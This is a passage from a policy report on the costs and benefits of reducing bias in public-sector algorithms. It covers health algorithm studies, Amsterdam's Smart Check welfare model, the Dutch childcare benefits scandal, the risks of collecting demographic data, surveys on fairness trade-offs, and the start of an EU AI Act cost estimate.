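A trial at seven colleges provides firmer evidence. Its algorithm for placing students in remedial or college-level courses narrowed racial and ethnic disparities without lowering the share who passed. Each student saved $150. The government spent $140 per student on the system and saved $230 in subsidies, so the MVPF was again infinite. The narrower disparities did not affect the MVPF.

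All four examples compare an algorithm with human judgement or a simpler rule. To value bias mitigation, an agency would have to compare an algorithm with a fairer version of it. In the earlier invented example, retraining cost £18,000 and prevented 12 wrongful investigations. If each investigation cost the claimant £1,000 and the agency £500, the MVPF would be £12,000 ÷ (£18,000 − £6,000), or 1. If each cost the agency more than £1,500, retraining would pay for itself and the MVPF would be infinite. Infinite values cannot be ranked, so an agency choosing between such options should compare their net benefits in money.

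### Health gains and how they are shared

Health economists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poor health counts for less. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis estimates the total gains and costs of a treatment or programme and how they are shared between groups. In *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Comes of Age*, Cookson, Griffin and colleagues (2021) cite a review of 54 such studies, of which 78 per cent found a favourable effect on equity and 6 per cent an unfavourable one. They warn that this may partly reflect which results get published.

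Khor, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Term Health Disparity Impacts of Clinical Algorithms*, examined an algorithm that helps doctors decide who should have chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery. They simulated 30 years of costs and health for 4,839 patients in California under current practice, under a version of the algorithm that uses race, and under a version that does not.

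In an earlier version of the study, *Incorporating Equity into Healthcare Decision Making Around New Technologies*, Khor (2024) assumed that patients would receive chemotherapy if their predicted risk of dying within five years was above 15 per cent. She removed race from the existing algorithm by setting its effect to zero. The simulation also allowed for cancers that had returned without appearing in the records, because hospitals record recurrences less completely for some racial groups. The researchers read the clinical notes of 342 patients to estimate the delays in recording recurrences.

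Compared with current practice, the algorithm with race gave the average patient 0.048 more QALYs (about 18 days in full health) and cost $3,221 more, or about $67,000 per QALY gained. The algorithm also narrowed the racial gap by 0.20 QALYs. Khor measured this gap between Asian and Pacific Islander patients and Black patients, the groups with the highest and lowest life expectancy.

Leaving out race hardly affected average health or costs. But 13 per cent fewer Black patients received chemotherapy. Black patients lost an average of 0.07 QALYs each, and the gap widened by 0.13 QALYs. It widened in 94 per cent of the simulations that tested uncertain assumptions. At $100,000 per QALY, the loss is worth $7,000 per Black patient, compared with four cents in the diabetes study.

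Much of the difference probably comes from the threshold. In the diabetes study, patients at the threshold by definition gain nothing from screening. For colon cancer, a clinical expert chose the 15 per cent threshold, and the simulation assumed that chemotherapy roughly halves the rate of recurrence or death. Patients just above the threshold may therefore lose a lot if the algorithm misses them. Removing race from a finished algorithm is also crude, and retraining it without race might do less harm.

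Analysts can combine average health and inequality in one score, using the same formula as alpha fairness. They convert costs into QALYs and subtract them from the health gains. They then calculate the level of health that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment* cites a range of 0.5 to 3.0 for inequality aversion, which corresponds to α.

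Suppose one algorithm gives two equal-sized groups 12.0 and 10.0 QALYs, and another gives them 11.7 and 10.2. The first produces more health in total, but the second is better if inequality aversion is above about 2.5. *A Threshold Inequality Aversion Parameter Approach to Interpret Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Results* recommends reporting this switching value because the right level of aversion is usually unknown. The level matters less in the colon cancer study, where leaving out race widened the gap without a noticeable gain in average health, so even a modest aversion to inequality favours including race.

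### Benefits that these methods leave out

These estimates mostly cover only the immediate decision or one kind of outcome. A family refused a mortgage may miss years of rising house prices and the chance to build a credit record that would help with its next application. Blattner and Nelson describe how a thin credit file can lead to refusals that keep it thin, but their 8-point estimate covers only one round of applications. It also leaves out people who never apply because they expect to be refused.

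None of the calculations includes a value for the humiliation of a wrongful accusation, greater trust in the institution, or the stigma that patients may feel when a doctor uses their race to predict disease. Coots and colleagues discuss trust and stigma as reasons to leave race out, but do not subtract them from the $1.50.

People may also value equal treatment even when it doesn't affect them. The colon cancer study measures inequality in health but not how much the public would give up to reduce it. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) shows how economists could include such preferences in a social welfare function. He also notes that people define equity differently. If a treatment works better for one group than another, treating both groups at the same rate produces unequal health, so researchers would have to ask people which kind of equality they want before asking what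 they would pay for it.

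## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare screening model

Many estimates of the value of fairer algorithms come from simulations. Amsterdam tested a model on real welfare applicants after mitigating its bias, and the forecast, spending and results are public.

The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers reviewed every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators. Investigators could ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced, and payments could be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find real problems in a larger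 share of cases.

### What the model used and how the city defined fairness

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers chose a type of model that lets staff see how it reaches a score. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly.

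The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads an AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, warned that these records could contain label bias from caseworkers' past mistakes about some ethnic groups. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. The training cases were also unrepresentative of the people the model would assess. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

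To judge fairness, the city compared the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure differs from the false positive rate, which counts only people whose applications were in order. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published these results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
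|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of correct applications flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows a bias against Dutch applicants. The city rejected the last measure because, in its view, the measure tested efficiency rather than the effect on vulnerable groups.

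The city's own measure was fairly lenient. The figures imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch applications and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. If the city had brought the non-Dutch share of wrongful flags down to 13.7 per cent, a non-Dutch applicant with a correct application would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant.

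### The first test and the reweighting

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

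The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The engineers responded by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. Nationality was never an input to the model, but the engineers needed each person's nationality to calculate the weights and check the result.

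After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city stated in a public register of government algorithms (*Researchworthiness*, Algorithm Register) that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

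The engineers had corrected only for nationality, so the bias against men remained. Reweighting also substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city had not checked for bias against parents, which the journalists found later.

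### The pilot

The best-supported dates for the live pilot are April to August 2023. They appear on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, and in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against profiling that draws on the city's final evaluation. The city's register entry, written before the pilot, gives the planned dates as April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August.

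Smart Check assessed 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26 per cent). Applicants could opt out, but nobody did. A staff member went through a six-question checklist for each flagged application and decided whether it needed an investigator.

According to the journalists, the model failed on both of its aims. It mostly led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

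The city judged the model more favourably. It concluded that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Neither account of the model's performance is very reliable. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two methods on the same applications. The accounts may also differ in what they count, because the checklist could clear a flagged applicant before any investigation began.

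The model probably flagged too many people because it was trained mostly on cases that deserved investigation, which led it to overestimate how common such cases are among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women, a 22 per cent difference would mean that the model wrongly flagged 14.2 per cent of women and 11.6 per cent of men. By the usual formula for fairness audits, an auditor would need about 2,700 people of each sex to detect that gap reliably, but the pilot had about 790 of each.

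The pilot is good evidence that passing a bias test on past applications does not ensure that a model will be fair on new ones. It supports few conclusions about reweighting in general, because it tested one model for five months with a threshold that was probably wrong. The same weights might have worked better with a larger and more typical set of training cases.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. But in late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed to end it on 17 April 2024.

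Çapkurt, vice-chair of the city's personal data commission, objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty. She argues that the question is how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise the undesirable kinds. The city had chosen a fairness measure, but requiring certainty amounts to tolerating no bias at all, a standard that no pilot could have met, however large.

### What the city expected and what it spent

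| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | €2.4 million a year | No lasting saving |
| People spared debt collection | Up to 125 | No lasting benefit |
| Staff effort | | About €500,000 |
| Contract with Deloitte, a consultancy | | €35,000 |

If the city's forecast had been right, Smart Check would have recovered its costs in less than three months. Even a 22 per cent chance of achieving the forecast saving for a single year would have justified spending €535,000, so the project's failure does not prove that starting it was a mistake. But this calculation leaves out the cost of running the system and the harm to people it wrongly flagged. The saving may also overstate the gain to society, because any part of it that came from lower benefit payments would have been a transfer from applicants to the city. A policy maker would have to decide how much weight to give applicants' loss of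 money they were not entitled to.

The €500,000 covers the whole project, not just the work of making the model fair. Over several years, staff designed the model, prepared the data, consulted outside bodies, wrote impact assessments and ran the pilot, most of which they would have done without any bias correction. The work was spread across existing teams, so the city could give only a rough total, with no separate figure for bias testing and reweighting. To find the cost of mitigation, an agency would need to record the hours spent on it separately from the start.

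The value of the fairness work is just as hard to isolate. Reweighting did not produce a model the city was willing to use, but the bias tests gave the alderman the information he needed to stop before the city used the model to assess every applicant. Stopping was beneficial if the model would have treated people worse than caseworkers did, but the pilot did not establish whether it would have.

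### Was it worth attempting?

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had opposed the project from the beginning. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council called for the project to end. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to treating age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control. In response, the city removed age and some other inputs but continued the project.

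The pilot figures partly support the council's argument. If 3 per cent of the 1,582 applications were fraudulent, or about 47, then at least 361 of the 408 flagged applicants had committed no fraud. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt when it reclaims the money. That reply depends on the model finding such mistakes better than caseworkers could.

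Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also recommended stopping. He thought the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He warned that reweighting could leave bias against intersecting groups, such as migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. He asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

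Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, asked what else the money could have bought and recalled a colleague's suggestion of hiring more people to contact residents personally. If one such worker cost €80,000 a year, €535,000 would pay for between six and seven for a year. But most of that sum was existing staff time, so cancelling the project earlier would have freed data scientists for other work without necessarily providing money for outreach workers. The comparison also needs an estimate of what outreach would have achieved, and nobody supplied one.

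Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, made the main argument against stopping the model, which was that the city would go back to relying on caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found caseworkers biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, and noted that the city had made no systematic attempt to correct its caseworkers' bias. The city had promised a report on that bias but postponed it several times.

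Berkers is right that the model should be compared with the process that would otherwise continue. Rejecting a biased model makes applicants better off only if the alternative is less biased or harms fewer people. The high number of applicants flagged in the pilot counted against the model, but the city could have reduced it by raising the threshold. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated. But she and other advocates wanted the city to deal with burdensome paperwork, officials' distrust of claimants, and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, rather than look to a better screening tool as the remedy.

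### The childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam was cautious in large part because of a national scandal. Until 2020 the Dutch benefits office used a risk model developed by Deloitte to choose which childcare and rent benefit claims to check. The model could select people based on characteristics such as nationality. Çapkurt reports that the people it rated high-risk were disproportionately single parents without Dutch nationality, with household incomes below €20,000 and several children in care. According to Pulitzer Center, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Many fell into debt, some into poverty, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

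The state pays at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim, according to questions from the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2026). The government told the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, that more than 69,000 parents had applied and that officials had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025. It expected the whole recovery operation to cost no more than €11.6 billion, according to its answers on the website of the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026). Besides compensating parents, the operation aims to help families rebuild their lives, according to the official progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026).

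The recovery budget is about 22,000 times what Amsterdam spent on Smart Check. A fairer comparison is that Amsterdam's €535,000 would cover the minimum compensation for about 18 parents. A city that expected its project to prevent that many cases of comparable harm could justify the spending for that reason alone.

At most part of the €11.6 billion was the cost of failing to test an algorithm for bias, because parents also suffered from harsh rules, heavy demands for evidence and strict debt collection. Staff made the decisions on benefits, although some told the accountancy firm PwC that they may have searched a high-scoring parent's documents extra carefully for something to confirm the score. PwC often could not establish whether an investigation involving the scores had led the office to stop or reclaim benefits. A fairer model under the same rules might have spread wrongful accusations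 more evenly without preventing many of them.

In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which the government set up partly because of the scandal, recommended halting data-driven profiling in the enforcement of fraud and criminal law until the government can show that it is safe. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that the commission accepted that a halt would seriously affect public agencies, but warned that continuing without strong safeguards risked lasting social damage and "high recovery costs". Its chair, Joyce Sylvester, said the government must demonstrate that profiling works and does no harm.

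Smart Check could not have met that standard, because the city could not rule out discrimination. Amsterdam's caseworkers have never had to meet it, and their screening would continue if data-driven profiling stopped.

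## Interviews and surveys on demographic data and acceptable trade-offs

Amsterdam's engineers needed each applicant's nationality to correct their model's bias. Keeping such records burdens the people they describe, which is easy to overlook when budgeting.

### What people risk by giving their data

The most familiar risk is a loss of privacy. An employer or official who sees a record of someone's ethnicity or sexuality can use it to discriminate against them. Removing names only partly protects people, because other details can still identify them. Andrus and Villeneuve add that people may change their behaviour once they know an organisation records their group. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer of them disclosed it.

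Records can also misclassify people. The ethnicity someone ticks on a form may differ from the one strangers assume, so an audit based on forms could miss discrimination based on appearance. Broad categories such as "Asian American and Pacific Islander" can hide a disadvantaged group inside a larger one. A form that offers only two sexes has no correct option for a non-binary person.

Organisations may later use the data for something people never agreed to. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, a tool trained partly on demographic data, to predict reoffending and guide rehabilitation in prison. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to decide which prisoners to send home during the pandemic.

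Collection can also widen surveillance, including of people who gave no data themselves. Andrus and Villeneuve cite US immigration authorities, who bought mobile phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. One person's consent doesn't cover the risks to others, so an analyst should consider everyone in the group. Whoever holds the data also largely decides what counts as fair. A company could adjust its system until it passes a test of its own choosing, and debate over the test could distract from whether the system should exist at all. That question was the main concern of Amsterdam's Participation Council.

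Cooper and Abrams (2021) argue in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* that collecting more data can itself be unfair. They object to "active fairness", the practice of gathering more information about members of a disadvantaged group so that a model predicts better for them. In the United States these are often people the authorities already watch closely, such as Black activists, Muslims and immigrants. The disadvantaged group would give up more privacy to make the model fair, while the advantaged group would give up nothing.

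Cooper and Abrams also criticise models that assume disclosure harms everyone equally. A transgender person risks more by revealing their gender identity than others do. An agency could account for this by adding a monetary value for the harm to the price of a record. In the earlier budget example, valuing the extra intrusion on each member of the smaller group at £20 would triple the effective cost of their £10 records. The agency would then stop favouring that group at about 680 records instead of 1,400. The £20 is invented, and a real agency would struggle to justify any particular figure. Cooper and Abrams suggest instead asking how much surveillance is tolerable. The answer might be none, or it might be a few especially informative facts about each person.

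### Disparities that stay hidden

An agency without demographic data may never learn that it treats one group worse. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off*, examined this problem in the US government, which has limited its data collection for about 50 years. The Privacy Act of 1974 tells agencies to collect only the personal data they need, and the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 makes it slow to add a question to a form.

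In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes treated groups equitably. Of the 25 agencies that filed plans, 21 said a lack of demographic data was a substantial barrier. Eight planned to change their forms, four to link their records to other datasets, two to run surveys and one to infer the missing data. Thirteen gave only partial or generic descriptions of what they would do.

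Limiting collection did not always protect people from being classified. As late as 2022, the Department of Agriculture recorded race by "visual observation" when it had no other information. This gave people less say over their own records than asking them on a form would have.

The figure of 21 agencies shows how common the data problem was, but not how many disparities it hid. Some organisations may also prefer not to know whether they discriminate. Andrus and Villeneuve note that a company that discovers discrimination can face legal liability if it has no plan to correct it. As an example of the harm from missing records, they note that many American states and local authorities left race out of their early Covid-19 data, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were to the virus.

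These two positions mostly concern different data, so they conflict less than they appear to. Cooper and Abrams object to gathering more facts about individuals to improve predictions, while Gupta and colleagues want group labels to check results. Checking takes far fewer records. In the earlier audit example, fewer than 1,400 people were enough to detect a five-point gap in error rates, so an agency with 100,000 claimants could leave more than 98 per cent unlabelled. An agency that sets a separate threshold for each group, by contrast, must know everyone's group.

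Gupta and colleagues also propose separating the people who check for bias from those who make decisions. For example, the Treasury's tax analysts could receive census data on race that tax auditors could not access. This reduces the risk of misuse but may not reassure everyone. Officials worry that even voluntary questions about race will lower response rates or discourage people from applying.

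### Ways to avoid asking everyone

An agency can obtain group labels without asking each person for them, or analyse the labels without seeing them. Andrus and Villeneuve discuss several methods but give no prices or accuracy rates.

| Method | How it works | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Software guesses each person's group, for example from their surname and postcode | Wrong guesses; few categories; people have no say |
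| Labelling by staff | Paid workers judge each person's group from images or text | Wages; some characteristics are not visible |
| Trusted third party | An outside body holds the labels and reports only the results | Contracts and oversight |
| Encrypted computation | Computers calculate group totals while the labels stay encrypted | Specialist work; suits only basic calculations |
| Anonymisation | Analysts merge categories or add random errors | Less precise results, especially for small groups |
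| Voluntary panel | People choose to provide their own details for an agreed purpose | Recruitment; volunteers may be untypical |

Inference is common because it is cheap and needs nobody's cooperation, but its errors can hide a gap between groups. In the invented benefits agency, the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of correct claimants in the larger group and 40 per cent in the smaller one. If software misclassified a tenth of each group, regardless of whether the model had flagged them, the correct claimants it labelled as the smaller group would include 108 who belong there and 80 who don't. Their measured false positive rate would be 27 per cent, against 10 per cent for everyone else. Software that classifies 90 per cent of people correctly would conceal almost half of the 30-point gap.

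Detecting the smaller gap would take nearly three times as many people per group. If wrong guesses are more common among flagged claimants, the distortion could be larger or in the opposite direction. An agency can check the guesses by asking a small sample of people which group they belong to and comparing the answers.

Deliberately adding random errors has a similar effect, except that the analyst knows the error rate and can correct the average result, though this doesn't restore the lost precision. Merging categories until nobody is identifiable can remove the smallest intersecting groups from the audit.

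Encryption and third parties protect people's records from exposure, but they do not correct a wrong category or give anyone control over how the agency uses the results. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore also favour data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages data that people have pooled voluntarily, and data cooperatives, which the members run themselves. Members could choose the categories and decide which fairness tests to allow. But companies are unlikely to work with such bodies unless someone makes them, and the members would need some expertise in fairness testing.

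Asking people directly probably gives the most accurate demographic labels, but many will not answer. If a quarter of those invited join a panel, an agency that needs 1,360 people must invite about 5,400. Sending more invitations won't make the panel representative if the people who most distrust the agency refuse. Paying participants would attract more people, but especially those who need the money, so poorer people would give up more of their privacy. Deleting the labels after use, as the EU rule on sensitive data requires, limits later misuse but means collecting them again for the next audit.

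### What staff at a benefits department reported

For *Investigating algorithmic bias mitigation in the public sector*, Beresford (2023) interviewed four data scientists and two policy analysts at the UK Department for Work and Pensions in 2020. They were building a system that would use data from Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, to analyse trials quickly. Its first trial tested whether some jobseekers could deal with the department online instead of meeting an adviser, or "work coach".

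Getting data could take up to six months. Staff had to explain why they needed it, specialists reviewed the request, and technicians granted access only when they updated the servers. If an agency needs data to correct a model already in use, the model will keep making the same errors during the wait.

Staff mostly described ethics as following data protection law. They left sex, race and postcode out of their models unless a project called for them, although a model can be biased without these inputs. They felt a duty to the public but were accountable to the department. Beresford found no way for claimants to hold the department to account for possible harms, and claimants had no part in assessing the risks. The data scientists were not sure they had seen all the ethics documents, because policy analysts handled them.

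When asked about fairness, staff pointed to the random assignment of claimants to the online or face-to-face service. They also checked that both groups received similar numbers of sanctions (benefit cuts for breaking the rules), partly because the Treasury feared that the online service would be more lenient. This check compared the two services, so it would not have revealed a higher rate of sanctions for disabled claimants if that rate was equally high in both.

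The bias that staff did find came from how people recorded data. Work coaches seemed to skip the eligibility questionnaire when a claimant was obviously unsuitable for the trial, for example because of a severe disability or poor English. This made the two groups less comparable, and a mitigation algorithm would not have supplied the missing questionnaires.

One data scientist worried that online claimants might be forgotten without regular meetings. Yet Beresford cites research in which many claimants felt these meetings harmed their mental health. Staff had to guess what claimants would consider fair, and may have guessed wrong.

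The interviewees were six volunteers working on one project, which ended early because of Covid-19. They may have cared more about bias than their colleagues did. The department considered its fraud detection work too sensitive to study, so the interviews don't show how staff approach the models most likely to lead to false accusations.

### What claimants and non-claimants would trade

Surveys can replace some of the guesswork about which trade-offs people accept. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people whether they would accept more wrongful rejections in return for faster benefit decisions.

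| | First US survey | UK survey | Second US survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2022 | September 2022 | December 2024 |
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Share claiming benefits | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Choice | A public servant or an AI program | A public servant or an AI program | Two AI programs |
| Wait with a public servant | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Increase in wrongful rejections accepted | 2.4% for each week saved | 5% for each week saved | 0.2% for each 1% cut in the wait |

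In the first survey, participants saw 36 combinations of speed and error. The AI program was one to six weeks faster than a public servant and made 5 to 30 per cent more wrongful rejections. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest tried to answer as the other group would.

For every combination, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept the AI, by an average of 5.9 points. The difference in the British survey was 5.7 points. These differences are modest on a 100-point scale, and opinions varied widely within each group. Non-claimants made up four-fifths of the representative American sample, so the overall average was about 4.7 points above the claimants' average and only 1.2 below the non-claimants'.

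Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' acceptance of the AI, by 6.4 points in the first survey and by 4.2 points in the British survey, even though in Britain they earned 3p for each answer close to the true average. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits, or who knew current claimants, did not clearly guess better. An official who tries to imagine a claimant's view may therefore get it wrong, even with good intentions and some relevant experience.

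The second American survey suggests why the groups differ. Claimants gave about half as much weight to speed as non-claimants did, but nearly the same weight to errors. A department that justifies an error-prone system by its speed may be offering claimants a benefit they value less than other voters do.

The exchange rates are easy to misread. The second American survey gave a wrongful rejection rate of 30 per cent for public servants, so a 10 per cent increase meant 33 per cent. To save a week, or 12.5 per cent of the wait, participants would accept a 2.5 per cent increase, which would raise the rate to only about 30.8 per cent. The reported designs of the other surveys give no starting rate, so participants may have taken "5% more" to mean five extra rejections per 100 applications. An agency that misread the figure could accept several times as many extra errors as people had agreed to.

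Dong and colleagues did not ask about errors that affect one ethnic group or sex more than another. Their surveys help with judging the harm of a wrongful rejection, but not with deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller fairness gap.

### Paying more to reach Spanish speakers

Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues come closer to that question in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, a study of advertising for food assistance. They tested Google advertisements in San Diego County for GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for SNAP, the American programme once known as food stamps. Depending on the bidding method, each application from the Spanish-language campaign cost on average 1.4 or 3.8 times as much as one from the English-language campaign.

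Spanish speakers made up 23 per cent of adults in poverty in the county but only about 7 per cent of those who applied through the advertisements. The table shows the daily results of dividing a fixed budget under the costlier bidding method. The third row is based on the researchers' assumption that results change in proportion to spending.

| Budget for Spanish advertisements | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants | Total | Spanish speakers' share |
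|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

Matching the share of Spanish speakers among people in poverty would mean about eight fewer applicants a day. Koenecke and colleagues describe this version of the trade-off as losing six English speakers for each Spanish speaker gained, but their daily figures (29 lost for 10 gained) give a ratio of only about three to one.

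They then surveyed 1,532 Democrats and Republicans. Each participant compared every pair of six ways to divide the budget. In the costlier version, 27 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans preferred the option with the most applicants. Most participants in both parties would therefore accept fewer applicants overall to reach more Spanish speakers. GetCalFresh has since changed its budget to recruit Spanish speakers roughly in proportion to their share of people in poverty.

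### From survey answers to a distributional weight

We can convert answers like these into a distributional weight. Moving from the first row of the table to the third gains about 4 Spanish-speaking applicants and loses about 12 English-speaking ones, a ratio of 2.9 before rounding. A person who finds the two rows equally good values a Spanish-speaking applicant 2.9 times as much as an English-speaking one, and a person who prefers the third row values them at least 2.9 times as much.

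However, a single fixed weight describes many people's answers badly. The exchange rate is the same throughout the table, so anyone with a fixed weight above 2.9 would spend the whole budget on Spanish advertisements, and anyone with a lower weight would spend none of it on them. Many participants chose something in between. They seem to value an extra Spanish-speaking applicant highly while the group is underrepresented, and less once it no longer is.

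Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, allow for this with a penalty on unequal spending:

score = average value of the outcomes − λ × difference between spending per person in a group and overall

With more than two groups, the formula subtracts a penalty for each one. Unlike a fixed weight, the penalty does not favour going beyond equal spending. Policy makers compare realistic options, and the analyst picks the λ that best fits their choices. The same method applies to the share of applicants in San Diego. A person who prefers the third row to the first gives up about 8 applicants a day to bring the Spanish-speaking share 15 points closer to 23 per cent, so their λ is at least half an applicant a day per point.

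The researchers also asked 136 Americans about rides to court in a city like the one in the earlier example. The vast majority would accept fewer court appearances to give Black residents more rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans preferred to give Black residents about half of the rides, though opinions ranged widely within each party.

Officials may only need to know whether the weight exceeds the switching value, which was 1.14 for group B in the invented support programme. If that programme had 1,000 places, a survey could ask whether people would rather reach 660 people in need and give 300 places to group B, or reach 654 and give 400 places to group B. Those who choose the second option give group B a weight of at least 1.14.

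### Whose preferences should count

How a question is framed can change the answer. Koenecke and colleagues also asked the same participants whether they would rather recruit one Spanish speaker or several English speakers (three in one version, six in another). Most people in both parties chose the English speakers. Taken literally, many participants' answers implied a lower weight on recruiting Spanish speakers than their choices between whole budgets did. Meier (2023), in *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs*, similarly concludes that people judge public programmes intuitively, without working through explicit trade-offs, and that how information is presented probably affects how well they judge. Survey participants also lose nothing by choosing the generous option, and may pick the answer they think researchers want.

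Survey answers can also include prejudice. In some versions of the San Diego question, Koenecke and colleagues reversed the costs so that English speakers were more expensive to reach. Republicans were still the most likely to prefer recruiting as many English speakers as possible, though most Republicans did not. Efficiency can't explain that choice, and an average weight that included it would build a preference against Spanish speakers into the policy.

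A small group has little influence on an average, and a general survey may reveal almost nothing about its views. A representative sample of 1,000 people would include about 20 from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population, so the margin of error for that group would be about 22 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would require surveying about 400 members of the group. Koenecke and colleagues lacked the money to translate their survey into Spanish or aim it at SNAP recipients, though they regard these groups' views as essential.

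Even a perfect survey would measure only what people are willing to give up, not what they owe. A claimant whom an agency wrongly accuses of fraud deserves a fair hearing even if most taxpayers would rather save the money. Asking the affected group doesn't settle the question either, because people who are used to poor treatment may ask for too little. Public preferences are a better guide to dividing an advertising budget than to deciding how many false accusations a minority should bear.

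An agency that uses a survey should calculate separate weights from the responses of the affected group and the general public, and apply them only to options that respect everyone's rights. If the two weights lead to different options, officials have to choose which group's weight to use and give their reasons. Otherwise, the difference between the weights doesn't affect the decision.

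## Official cost estimates and legal tests

When governments regulate algorithms, they usually publish an estimate of what the rules will cost. The most detailed estimate that covers fairness is for the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. The Commission hired the think tank CEPS and two consultancies to estimate the cost of five requirements for high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Their report, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo et al., 2021), estimated that meeting all five would cost €29,277 a year for a system worth €170,000, or 17 per cent of its value.

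### How the study reached €29,277

Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, a common European method for measuring the burden of regulation. They worked in three steps:

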